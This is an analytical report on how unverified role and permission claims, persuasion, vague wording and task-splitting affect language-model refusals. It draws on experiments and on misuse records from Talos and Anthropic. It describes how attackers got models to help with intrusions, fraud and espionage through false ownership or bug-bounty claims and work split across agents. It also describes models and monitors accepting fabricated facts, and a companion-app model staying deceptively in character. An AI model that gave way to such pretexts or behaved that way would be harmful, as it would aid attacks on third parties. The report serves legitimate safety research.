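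In an invented example, 100,000 people send the same request and 1% of them are malicious. A relevant profession is claimed by 600 of the 1,000 malicious senders (60%) and 39,600 of the 99,000 honest ones (40%). Of the 40,200 people who make the claim, about 1.5% are therefore malicious. The claim slightly raises the chance that a sender is malicious, even though nearly everyone who makes it is honest.

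The calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of malice start at 1 to 99, and the claim multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(C | M) / P(C | H) = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

A claimed profession or permission is evidence of malice if malicious users are more likely than honest users to make the claim, and evidence of honesty if they are less likely to. If everyone makes the claim, it isn't evidence of either.

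A credential that someone has checked can be much stronger evidence than an unchecked claim. Suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 senders are honest and 1,000 are malicious, and that 40% of the honest senders hold a credential but only 0.5% of the malicious ones do, perhaps because they stole it. Then 5 of the 39,605 holders are malicious, about 0.013%, and the likelihood ratio is 1/80. But a model that helped only holders would turn away the 59,400 honest senders who have no credential.

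Anyone can make a claim, so its likelihood ratio can change once people learn what works. If only 10% of malicious senders made the claim, it would be good evidence of honesty, and only 0.25% of the people making it would be malicious. But if models then answered everyone who made it, the other malicious senders would have a reason to make it too. If they all did, the share would rise to about 2.5%.

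How much a claim or credential should affect the decision depends on the stakes. Suppose an answer does good worth B if the sender is honest and harm worth D if the sender is malicious. Answering does more good than harm on average if P(M) · D < P(H) · B. In the example, before the model sees any claim, this is true if D is less than 99 times B. The claim lowers that limit to 66 times B, and the credential raises it to 7,920 times B. So the unverified claim would change the right decision only in the fairly narrow range where D is between 66 and 99 times B, while the credential could justify answering much more dangerous requests.

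### Defenders who stated their permission

In the cyber defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, every prompt came from a student with permission to defend the system, so claims of authorisation or a defending role were true. The three models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned either, nearly twice the 11.6% refusal rate for the rest.

The two groups of prompts may have differed in other ways, though. A student who wants help reading a log file has no reason to mention permission, while one who wants a program that tries out default passwords does. If students explained themselves mostly when their request sounded bad, the models could have been reacting to the request rather than the explanation.

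Campbell and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the claim from that of the task. They had a language model remove signs of authorisation or affiliation from prompts while keeping the technical aim and any alarming terms. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the raw comparison because the task stays the same. But they describe rewording prompts that the models had already refused, and they don't report resending those prompts unchanged as a control. Models' answers vary between attempts, so some of the refusals might have disappeared anyway. The example they print also rewords the purpose, so it changes more than the claim, and it still mentions a cybersecurity challenge.

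The numbers are also small. The published rates imply that only about 140 of the 2,390 prompts counted as claiming authorisation, so the drop after rewording comes to roughly 11 prompts. Prompts with both an alarming term and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, but the rates imply there were only about ten of them. Campbell and colleagues identified claims by keywords, including phrases such as "our network", which may not be claims of permission. Their automatic counter also overcounted refusals. In a sample of 200 replies, it counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%.

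This is fair evidence that stating permission did not help the defenders, and weaker evidence that it hurt them. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may draw the model's attention to how sensitive the request is, or models may have learned to distrust such claims because people trying to trick them often pose as security researchers. In the second case, the models would have learned a likelihood ratio above 1. That ratio could be right for the examples used in safety training, where many of the people claiming permission are lying, and still be far too high for students at a competition.

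*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found no lasting refusals in similar work. Researchers ran four models 400 times against a deliberately vulnerable system, telling them that the testing was authorised. Any refusal ended after one reminder of the authorisation. However, every run included this claim, so the models might have attacked the system without it. An earlier draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude, but the researchers withdrew that figure after finding that they had counted server failures as refusals.

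### Authority and persuasion

A much larger experiment found that authority makes models more compliant. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (PNAS, 2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated drugs. They tested seven principles of persuasion from social psychology and paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, drug, principle and prompt version, for a total of 126,000. A pilot had identified drugs for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so persuasion could change how often they complied.

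Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. For authority it rose from 25% to 35%.

In the authority prompts, the user described a plainly made-up scene in which a famous scientist asked the question. In the control, a stranger asked it in the same scene, so the extra ten points seem to come from who was asking. Because the user never claimed to be the scientist, the experiment didn't test whether claiming to be a doctor works.

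Compliance rose from 23% to 45% when the person asking was a relative instead of a stranger, though being a relative is no evidence of a legitimate need for a controlled drug. This casts doubt on the idea that models comply more with the scientist because they treat the scientist's standing as evidence of a legitimate purpose. Meincke and colleagues think models pick up such habits from human writing, in which people defer to experts and treat their own group more leniently. They also warn against ranking the seven principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on the wording.

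*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports a similar effect between models. When researchers gave two models roles of unequal status, the lower-status model was more likely to comply with an unsafe request from the other.

### Claims of permission and monitors

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested claims closer to those that real users make. Nine open models acted as monitors, approving or refusing requests with and without a note saying that someone had authorised the request. On average, the monitors approved 15.6% of 754 harmful prompts without the note and 29.8% with it. For 250 unsafe actions by AI agents, the average rose from 53.0% to 73.5%. Every monitor's approval rate rose on both tests. A note that explicitly marked the authorisation as unverified still raised the averages, to 22.5% and 62.9%.

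Hu also wrote 40 borderline actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation. This table gives the average approval rate for some of the monitors he tested on them, including two commercial ones.

| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim with no mark | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
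| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |

The models approved requests with an unmarked claim of authorisation almost exactly as often as requests with a verified one. Marking the claim "unverified" hardly changed the approval rate for Qwen2.5-3B, where mentioning authorisation was enough. In the other four models, the mark pushed approval below the rate for requests with no claim, as though an unverified claim were a warning sign. Some of that caution extended to safe requests. On 16 of these, Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate was 70% when the claim was unmarked and 40% when it was marked "unverified".

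In an agent system, one model often summarises or stores information for another, and the fact that an authorisation is unverified can get lost. Hu found that five models dropped this detail in 36% to 90% of cases when they compressed a note for storage. A later monitor would then treat a user's unsupported statement as fact. Telling monitors to reject unverified authorisation helped with some models, but others stayed vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests.

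### Claims that arrive later in a conversation

Chat assistants seem to handle at least one kind of unsupported claim well. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama 3.2 that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the claim.

Abbas and Xu then asked each model to check the claim by testing the user's knowledge. Claude declined because it could not check the answers against any reliable record. ChatGPT asked questions but said the answers could show knowledge but not identity. The other three each wrote a test, graded answers that Abbas and Xu had prepared without any insider credentials, and accepted the user as a developer. An outsider can pass such a test with public information, so a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was no reason to accept the claim.

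The mistake may not have had serious consequences. Qwen and Mistral replied that the new status brought no extra privileges, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets such as access keys. But the evidence for Qwen and Mistral is only self-reported, because Abbas and Xu did not send them harmful requests before and after to see whether their behaviour changed.

The timing of a claim can matter even when its wording stays the same. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models approve or deny refunds, insurance claims and other routine requests by applying written rules to verified records. In 130 cases, the rules required a denial because exactly one item was missing. The customer then made up a fact that would supply the missing item. The prompt labelled the customer's statements as unverified, so the models should have given the made-up fact no weight.

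In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 denied a claim for broken kitchen goods because there was no proof of ownership. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, but nothing was attached, and the model approved the claim. When Yao and colleagues put the same message in a fresh copy of the claim, the model denied it. With reasoning switched on, the model approved 22.4% of such follow-ups after a denial and 3.0% of the same messages in fresh requests.

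A follow-up to a denial differs from a fresh request in several ways, so Yao and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They put the false fact either in the original request or in a separate message after a neutral acknowledgement. They tested seven settings, each a model with reasoning switched on or off. Sending the fact separately led to more approvals in six of them, by 5 to 43 percentage points. The gap reappeared in four settings when they repeated the experiment, and it remained in three when both messages carried the same label. The gap is therefore well established for some models and uncertain for others.

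Models may be treating a later message as an update to the records. When Yao and colleagues added a line to say the records had been rechecked and were unchanged, the gap remained significant in only one setting. Pleading, insults and arguments without new facts raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points.

The study also tested a direct claim of authority, a forged approval from a supervisor. Seed-2.0-Mini accepted it far more often with reasoning switched on (42.1% of cases) than with it off (3.6%). GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model in the study, approved none of the requests that the rules denied.

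### Trust inside the model

The experiments so far changed what the user wrote and observed how the model responded. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for something that controls how far the models rely on a user. The paper defines trust as a willingness to act on the user's word despite the risk that it is mistaken or dishonest. Following earlier research on trust between people, it divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity.

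A person's profession mainly indicates ability, but the danger in a dual-use request comes from bad intentions. A real pharmacist knows how to handle a dangerous drug and could still intend to poison someone. So even a verified profession is reassuring only if people in that profession misuse the information less often than other people who ask for it.

Lasnier and colleagues used a language model to write 2,000 conversations, each with two possible replies. The trusting reply relied on something the user had said that the assistant could not check, and the distrustful reply did not. Both answered the user's question, so the distrustful reply was not simply a refusal. The researchers then trained vectors to steer models between the two. On 200 conversations held out for testing, adding the vectors made the trusting reply more likely and subtracting them made the distrustful one more likely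 in all six open models they tried.

The effect also appeared outside conversation. In one example, an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B read a list of bank transactions that contained a planted instruction to send money. The agent ignored the instruction and finished the user's task when the researchers turned its trust down, but sent the money when they turned it up. Lasnier and colleagues caution that such steering does not prove that models have a single direction for trust, separate from related tendencies such as agreeing with the user.

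Older work suggests that a model's internal representation of the user can matter more than what users say about themselves. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put statements of good character before harmful requests to Llama 2. Of the four favourable traits they tested, including altruism and respect for the law, only curiosity significantly increased the number of requests the model answered. The statements also tended to make it refuse harmless requests. But steering the model away from its internal representation of a selfish user raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 39% to about 52%. If this also holds for newer models, the impression a model forms over a long conversation could affect refusals more than any explicit claim.

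### Why the results conflict

These studies disagree partly because they tested models of different ages. *Beyond Simulations* put the same prompts to three successive OpenAI models, with and without a short statement of a harmless purpose, which is as hard to verify as a role claim. For prompts about eating disorders, the statement raised the rate of harmful answers from 18% to 34% in GPT-5 and from 58% to 83% in GPT-5.1. It made little difference in GPT-5.2, where the rate went from 54% to 52%. But without the statement, GPT-5.2 still gave harmful answers far more often than GPT-5, so a model that resists such claims is evidently not always safer overall.

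Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, also found that personas mattered less in more capable models. They studied false refusals in small and medium open models, with personas based on gender, race, religion and disability instead of profession. Google's Gemma 2 models were an exception to the trend, refusing more than the original Gemma models.

Newer models may also respond differently to a claim that looks like a tactic. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports an interview in which Meincke and Shapiro said that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects an attempt at persuasion. They had to make some of their prompts subtler for this reason, so their averages describe cues that the models often did not detect. This could help explain why an explicit statement of permission was associated with more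 refusals in Campbell's study, while a famous name in a made-up scene was associated with fewer in Meincke's.

The subject of the request probably matters too. False claims of authorisation are common in cybersecurity, and safety training is likely to include many of them. Insurance customers routinely give reviewers missing facts, most of which are true. A model trained on both kinds of text could treat users' claims as suspect in cybersecurity and accept them too readily in insurance.

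Claims also differ in how plausible they are and in what they would justify if true. Hardly any users of a chatbot helped to develop it, so a claim to be one of its developers is unlikely to be true. Permission to test a network is more common, and it bears directly on whether the test is acceptable. A famous scientist's reputation doesn't justify giving anyone instructions for making a drug.

Studies of the same model and the same claim could still seem to conflict if they measured different errors. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals of honest people, while Meincke and colleagues counted answers to requests that the models should have refused. A claim that made a model slightly more willing to answer everyone would look beneficial in the first kind of study and dangerous in the second. Researchers who want to know whether a model uses claims well would need to attach the same claims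 to harmful and harmless requests and see whether the model got better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Hu's tests come closest to this, and his monitors mostly became either more permissive or stricter with harmful and harmless cases alike.

### Should models ignore role claims?

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that models should judge a request by its technical content and ignore its stated purpose. They gave three frontier models two requests that involved collecting stored credentials and erasing logs, and that differed only in their introductions. The models refused one request and carried out the other.

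Their framework uses five properties instead:

- how much of an attack the model would be carrying out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the task requires
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users make such a request

The last property provides some of the evidence about intent that people might expect from a role claim. If legitimate users hardly ever need to erase logs after collecting credentials, a request to do so is evidence of malice before the user explains it. The user can't change that by adding a sentence, but they can hide it by splitting the task into smaller requests, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge.

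This approach is attractive because it makes lying useless. Attackers' logs contain false claims of ownership, and any model that rewards such claims gives people a reason to make more of them. The approach is also fairer to honest people who don't think to mention their job or aren't allowed to.

A model should still heed stated purposes that count against the user, even if it gives little weight to those that count in the user's favour. For example, hardly anyone would falsely say that they want to read a colleague's private letters, since saying so can only make the model less willing to help. The statement therefore has a high likelihood ratio and deserves a lot of weight.

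Favourable claims also deserve some weight because most people who make them are honest, even in the invented example where the claim counts slightly against them. A claim can also help show which answer would be useful. A nurse asking about an overdose may need a different level of detail from a worried parent, and if both answers are safe to give to anyone, relying on the claim adds no risk. Laboratories' written rules for their models also cover how to treat such claims.

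A claim is hardest to judge when it would decide whether the model helps at all. If the possible harm is small, the model should usually answer without a claim. If it is very large, a claim that anyone can make and the model can't verify is too weak to justify answering. Between these extremes, a claim that fits the rest of the conversation might reasonably change the decision. This middle range is probably narrow, and it shrinks as more malicious users learn to make the claim.

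By the same reasoning, models should not become much more suspicious when someone states a profession. In the example, refusing everyone who stated one would stop 600 malicious senders and turn away 39,600 honest ones. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 makes it hard to justify nearly doubling the refusal rate, as happened in Campbell's data, unless very many requests lie right at the boundary between answering and refusing.

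Verifying a claim is the obvious way to strengthen it, and some developers run programmes that check who their users are. But a model must also use this information well. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models as workplace agents on 135 pairs of identical requests. In each pair, the agent was supposed to carry out one request and refuse the other. The two cases differed either in the user's permissions or in whether the system had verified the author of a document.

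Without verified identities and permissions, the models carried out both the authorised and the unauthorised request in 55% of pairs. They handled both correctly in 5.8%, which could only be chance because the inputs were the same. When the system supplied verified identities and permissions, the share of pairs handled correctly rose to 49%. The models still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests, and the reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive. Siu and colleagues calculated that software blocking every unauthorised action would raise the share of pairs handled correctly only to 63%, because it cannot make a model carry out an authorised request.

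## What records of real misuse show

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in the experiments on wording and role claims, so those results can't show what people with harmful aims type. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of chat logs from AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini on attackers' machines. Talos found no encoded text or other elaborate tricks. Most of the time the attackers claimed to have permission, and the model did what they asked.

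### What the attackers told the models

Four approaches come up repeatedly in the logs, and they match properties of requests that the experiments studied.

| Approach | What the attacker did | Property involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership claim | Said that the equipment or website was theirs | Role claim |
| Competition or bug-bounty label | Described the target as part of a hacking contest, or of a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws | Role claim |
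| Neutral vocabulary | Described the steps of an attack in ordinary technical words | Lower explicitness |
| Split work | Spread the parts of a task over several sessions, files or AI agents | Omission |

One fraud operator saved a claimed role in the assistant's long-term memory, so every new session began with the statement that all targets had given prior approval.

Attackers also combined these approaches. Hephaestus, an automated attack toolkit, divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which was given the overall aim. Its instructions reportedly used neutral words. The operators broke into several systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that a model had objected. The case can't show whether dividing the work or using neutral words mattered more.

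Claims of permission did not always work. In some logs, the model asked for the address of a bug-bounty programme or a written agreement before it would test a company's systems, though it sometimes continued when the user simply repeated the claim. One operator may have been doing some legitimate consultancy. The model refused to attack a live website for this operator without written authorisation, but in other conversations it went ahead with password attacks after a short claim of ownership.

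### One claim about a mailing list

The bulk-mail case shows how much a single claim could change. The operator had tens of millions of old email addresses and wanted to know which still worked. The model was helping build a system to send each address a real message and record whether it arrived.

When the operator asked whether this was legal, the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It said that a company may tidy up a list of people who signed up for its own messages, but these addresses seemed to belong to other companies' customers, and the planned message falsely implied that the recipients had an account.

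The operator then claimed that the addresses came from about 50 million former users of their own service. The model reversed its judgment and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". Some datasets carried other companies' names, and the model suggested an innocent explanation that the operator had never offered.

The right answer depended on where the addresses came from. The model had no proof of this, but it did have some evidence. The dataset names contradicted the claim, and so did the operator, who elsewhere described the datasets as separate audiences, including 20 million shoppers from another business. Old blog and forum posts also described the service collecting new users' address books and sending invitations to their contacts. The model explained away the evidence it had. Yao found a similar weakness in experiments where customers made up a missing fact after a denial.

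### Objections that came after the tool

Another operator in the Talos logs asked for a tool to carry out a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with traffic until it stops responding, saying it was for testing the protection on their home network. The model asked about the target, accepted the answers and wrote the tool.

The model had already delivered the basic tool when the operator came back because devices were failing to connect. The devices turned out to be Android televisions, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model's objections grew stronger as these details emerged, and it kept objecting when the operator described the devices as their own virtual machines (simulated computers).

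The operator had left out the 2,000 televisions, a detail that gave the plan away because a test on a home network doesn't need them. It came up only because the tool needed repairs. Talos points out an earlier clue, which is that the operator called the tests "attacks". People doing genuine stress tests seldom do that.

Talos treats this as a case where safeguards accomplished little, which seems slightly harsh. The operator understood little of the code and depended on the model to fix it, so every later objection made the tool harder to improve. An earlier question about which devices would send the traffic might have done more if the operator had answered it truthfully.

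### Work that looked harmless in pieces

AI companies can see misuse through their own users' accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and withheld the larger purpose from the copies of Claude that carried them out. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data.

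Claude kept track of operations over several days and wrote detailed records of them, so it had a great deal of technical information about the attacks. But it had no reliable information about whether the targets had agreed to a test. It had the operators' claim of employment instead, and even if true, that claim would not have shown that the targets had agreed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of them show different uses of omitted details.

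| Operation | What the model was given | What the operators left out | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Small web-development jobs | That the pieces formed a kit for stealing passwords and spying on people | Fake login pages and spying software |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Separate programming and research tasks | The product that the software was for | Guidance software and flight simulations |
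| Dating-app studio based in China | Instructions to play a companion character | That the apps advertised every match as human and charged for contact | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks |

The Iranian case comes closest to a comparison between direct and split requests. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious, but Anthropic's safeguards "performed less consistently" once the operator had split the work. Anthropic doesn't give a rate for the split requests, so the size of the difference is unknown. In the Yemeni case, the safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The engineers test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

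The dating apps used more than 4,700 invented characters to talk to at least 25,000 people. According to Anthropic, the deception was not visible inside any single exchange. The payments and advertising were not, but the instructions also told the model never to admit that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls. Those are warning signs, although a harmless role-play app might use similar rules. In a few sampled conversations, the model identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, and still stayed in character, so missing information can't explain those replies.

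In a Russian procurement case, the operator used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says that the individual requests for quotes and suppliers seemed mundane, but the operator also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Omitted details therefore don't fully explain the case, because at least some of the requests included the incriminating purpose.

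Neutral vocabulary appears in Anthropic's records too. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic was using Claude to score the work of radio staff. When Claude pointed out that the scoring gave weight to politics, the operator kept that criterion but gave it a neutral name. In another case, developers who resold access to AI models had Claude write code that sent virologists' questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse to answer. They described this to Claude as reducing over-refusal, which was accurate but left out that some of the questions concerned research that could make viruses more dangerous.

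Vagueness can have purposes other than getting past a refusal. One researcher who was redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. This limited what readers would learn, and there is no indication that it persuaded Claude to help. Anthropic's biological safety classifier let most of this work through by design, because the classifier targets known weapons rather than new compounds. Anthropic does not assert that the researcher intended harm.

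### Fraud scripts

Fraud often requires less from a model than hacking does, because a message can deceive without containing anything unusual. In a September investigation, Reuters (2025) asked six chatbots for emails that would trick older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the fraudulent intent clear, but all six produced deceptive emails after mild coaxing or a simple excuse, such as that the email was for research or a novel.

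The reporters were investigating phishing, which means tricking people into revealing sensitive information or clicking on harmful links. Their research excuse was therefore close to the truth, and it might have been reasonable for a model to help even with full information about their purpose. But the test shows that the chatbots accepted the excuse without any way to check it.

It is harder to tell how much the excuses contributed. Grok refused one request, then fulfilled the same request in a new conversation a few minutes later. GPT-5 first refused to write deceptive emails, then wrote three after the reporter politely repeated the request without giving an excuse. Gemini refused to help a reporter who claimed to be a phishing researcher, but on the same day it helped another reporter who asked for an email on behalf of a phishing researcher. Some of the apparent success of excuses may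 come from trying again, as with the reworded prompts in Campbell's study.

The academic companion to the Reuters investigation was more systematic. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, put 40 prompts to each of six models, ten in each of four categories:

- openly malicious requests
- requests from someone who claimed to be a university researcher
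- requests that did not mention a criminal purpose
- requests stating that the model's safety features were off

Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models failed on at least 70% of the prompts in one or more categories. Each category had only ten prompts, so one answer changes a model's score in that category by ten percentage points.

The third category tests prompts that leave out the purpose of the request, and its results are difficult to interpret. One prompt asked for a message in which a grandchild in trouble urgently needs money from a grandparent. A fraudster could use that message, but so could a person who really needs help. Heiding and Lermen counted any resulting scam message as a failure. That makes sense if the purpose is fraud, but they had to assume it was, because the prompt gave no purpose.

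Heiding and Lermen also sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them, or 11%, clicked on a link. Reuters reported this alongside a figure from the security company Proofpoint, which found that 5.8% of the test scam emails its clients sent to employees had succeeded. But the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of emails. The volunteers received 268 emails, so the comparable rate is about 4.5%. The reporters had also picked the nine emails that seemed most convincing from several dozen. The study shows that such emails can fool people, but it doesn't show that AI made them more effective, because no group received emails written by people. Meta AI wrote one of the successful emails in response to a prompt that openly stated the aim of scamming people, so a pretext wasn't always necessary.

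Fraudsters also use models for routine language work. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they regularly used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions convincingly. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports similar uses by networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that the generated text may have been more engaging and less obviously foreign than the text in traditional scams.

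Requests that help a scam may need no false claim. In OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025), ChatGPT wrote short recruitment messages in six languages, offering high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. The pay is suspicious, but nothing in a job advert proves that the job doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a later Cambodian operation that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes. OpenAI began investigating it after a lead from WhatsApp, not because of anything the operators had typed into ChatGPT.

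### Why the records cannot give a success rate

The Talos logs became available because attackers accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. More careful attackers are therefore probably underrepresented, and they may use more elaborate methods than the simple claims that were enough for the attackers in these logs.

Failed attempts are also likely to be undercounted. Someone who gives up after one refusal leaves a short log and no victims, so investigators have little to notice. Without a count of failures, a method that is common among successes can appear to have caused them even if it didn't. Suppose that 90 of 100 successful attempts included a claim of permission. If 9,000 of 10,000 total attempts included the claim, then 1% succeeded with it and 1% without it, so it made no difference. If only 5,000 of the 10,000 included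 it, the claim was associated with a success rate nine times as high (1.8% versus 0.2%). Investigators cannot tell which case is true from the records, which contain some of the successes but not the total number of attempts.

Company reports have other limits. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers also switch between models. One company may therefore see only part of an operation. Harmful intent is sometimes uncertain even with full logs. Talos often could not tell whether someone was testing a system for a client or only claiming to in order to persuade the model.

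The organisations that publish these records have a commercial interest in what they report. Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products, and Talos's Nick Biasini told Axios that companies should build their own safeguards rather than trust those built into models. AI companies benefit from showing that they catch offenders. But Anthropic also admits that its safeguards performed worse on split tasks, and Talos reports several cases in which models objected, though neither finding serves its publisher's interest. Talos examined files on attackers' machines and Anthropic examined its users' accounts, and both found claims of legitimate security work and tasks split into innocent-looking pieces. It is therefore fairly certain that these methods sometimes work, but the records don't show how often.

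### What the pretext achieved and what skill achieved

An attack can still fail after a pretext gets the model to cooperate. The operator who received both refusals and help had the model try about 1.9 million passwords on one site, and none worked. Another operator described attacks on live services as a competition, and the model carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. It found surveillance camera recordings that the operator had no right to watch, but its attempt to take over a server failed.

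The operator in the bulk-mail case knew a lot about sending mail and little about programming. After the model accepted the claim about former users, it built most of the system, which never worked properly. None of the system's messages passed a standard check of the sender's identity during the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit them.

The espionage group did far more of the work itself. Its operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and their software tracked progress and passed results from one task to the next. They also had to check Claude's findings, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The operators got Claude to take part by claiming to work for a security firm, but that claim doesn't explain how they organised the campaign.

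Some attackers succeeded by switching to another model when the first one refused. A Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos logs spent a long time trying to get one model to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram. When it kept refusing, the operator used an uncensored model to carry out the attack and copy a database of more than 1,300 users.

Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Figures from Anthropic seem to conflict with this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity, and scored each on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score was weak, at 0.28.

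Talos judged how well the attackers' projects turned out, while the risk score measures how worrying an account's activity is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A beginner who gets a model to build a dangerous tool can score highly without ever making it work. The correlation also comes only from accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques, so it may not hold for attackers in general.

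The number of techniques used is also a poor measure of skill. The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the system the group built to link those techniques into attacks that ran with little human help.

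## Why the purpose cannot always be read from the prompt

Several operators in Anthropic's records sent Claude small jobs that an honest developer might have sent in much the same words. Reading those requests more carefully might not have helped. A short argument suggests that no model can avoid this kind of mistake, however capable it is, if it has only the text to go on:

1. Honest and malicious users can send identical text.
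2. A rule that sees only the text must treat identical texts alike.
3. It must therefore sometimes help a malicious user or refuse an honest one.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) applies this argument to dual-use requests. A question about how human antibodies recognise viruses, for example, could be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. Wybitul treats this as a separate problem from resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Even a model that resisted every jailbreak would lack information about who was asking.

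The second premise needs qualifying, because models choose their words partly at random and may answer a request once and refuse it a minute later. But a rule based only on the text still cannot refuse the malicious senders of a text more often than the honest senders of the same text. Suppose that 1,000 people type "open filing cabinet without key" and 20 of them want to read a colleague's file. A model that refuses half of them at random will, on average, refuse 490 honest people and help 10 malicious ones, and anyone it refuses can try again. "Text" here means everything the model receives, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, so the same five words are a different input in an app for trainee locksmiths.

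Wybitul calls the resulting decisions arbitrary, which seems too strong. The developer has to choose which mistake to make, but can weigh harm against benefit, as with role claims. In the cabinet example, where 2% of senders are malicious, the model should answer unless helping a malicious sender does more than 49 times as much harm as helping an honest one does good. But when honest and malicious people send the same text and both kinds of mistake matter, either choice does some harm or loses some benefit.

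### How often the texts are the same

There seems to be no published count of how often honest and malicious users send the same text. Exact matches are probably common among short questions and rare among long ones, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If malicious and honest users are about equally likely to send a text, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and small differences in wording don't help the model tell the two groups apart.

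The 115 dual-use prompts in Uppaal's collection show that people can easily write requests that fit both harmless and harmful purposes, but not how often users send them. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that about 0.85% of queries concern pathogens. Many of those must be plainly harmless, so unclear requests about pathogens presumably make up a smaller share of all queries. The share of unclear requests could be much higher in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use many of the same tools.

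Hiding in this way also limits a malicious user to the answers that honest people want. If hardly any honest person needs an answer, asking for it is evidence of malice, which is why Linder and colleagues wanted models to consider how often legitimate users make a request. The first premise is therefore strongest for common knowledge and routine work. Splitting a task makes the premise apply more widely, because honest people may often want each piece even if they rarely want the finished product.

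The two groups have more chances to differ in a long conversation. The operator in the Talos logs who wanted to test a home network could have been an ordinary customer at first, but that became much less plausible when nearly 2,000 televisions appeared. The argument still applies to each decision, because the model had to respond to each message before seeing the later ones.

### Clues in the style

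Malicious people sometimes write differently from others even when they ask for the same thing. The same operator, for example, called the tests "attacks". If such clues were common and reliable, requests from malicious people and from others would rarely be similar enough for the argument to hold.

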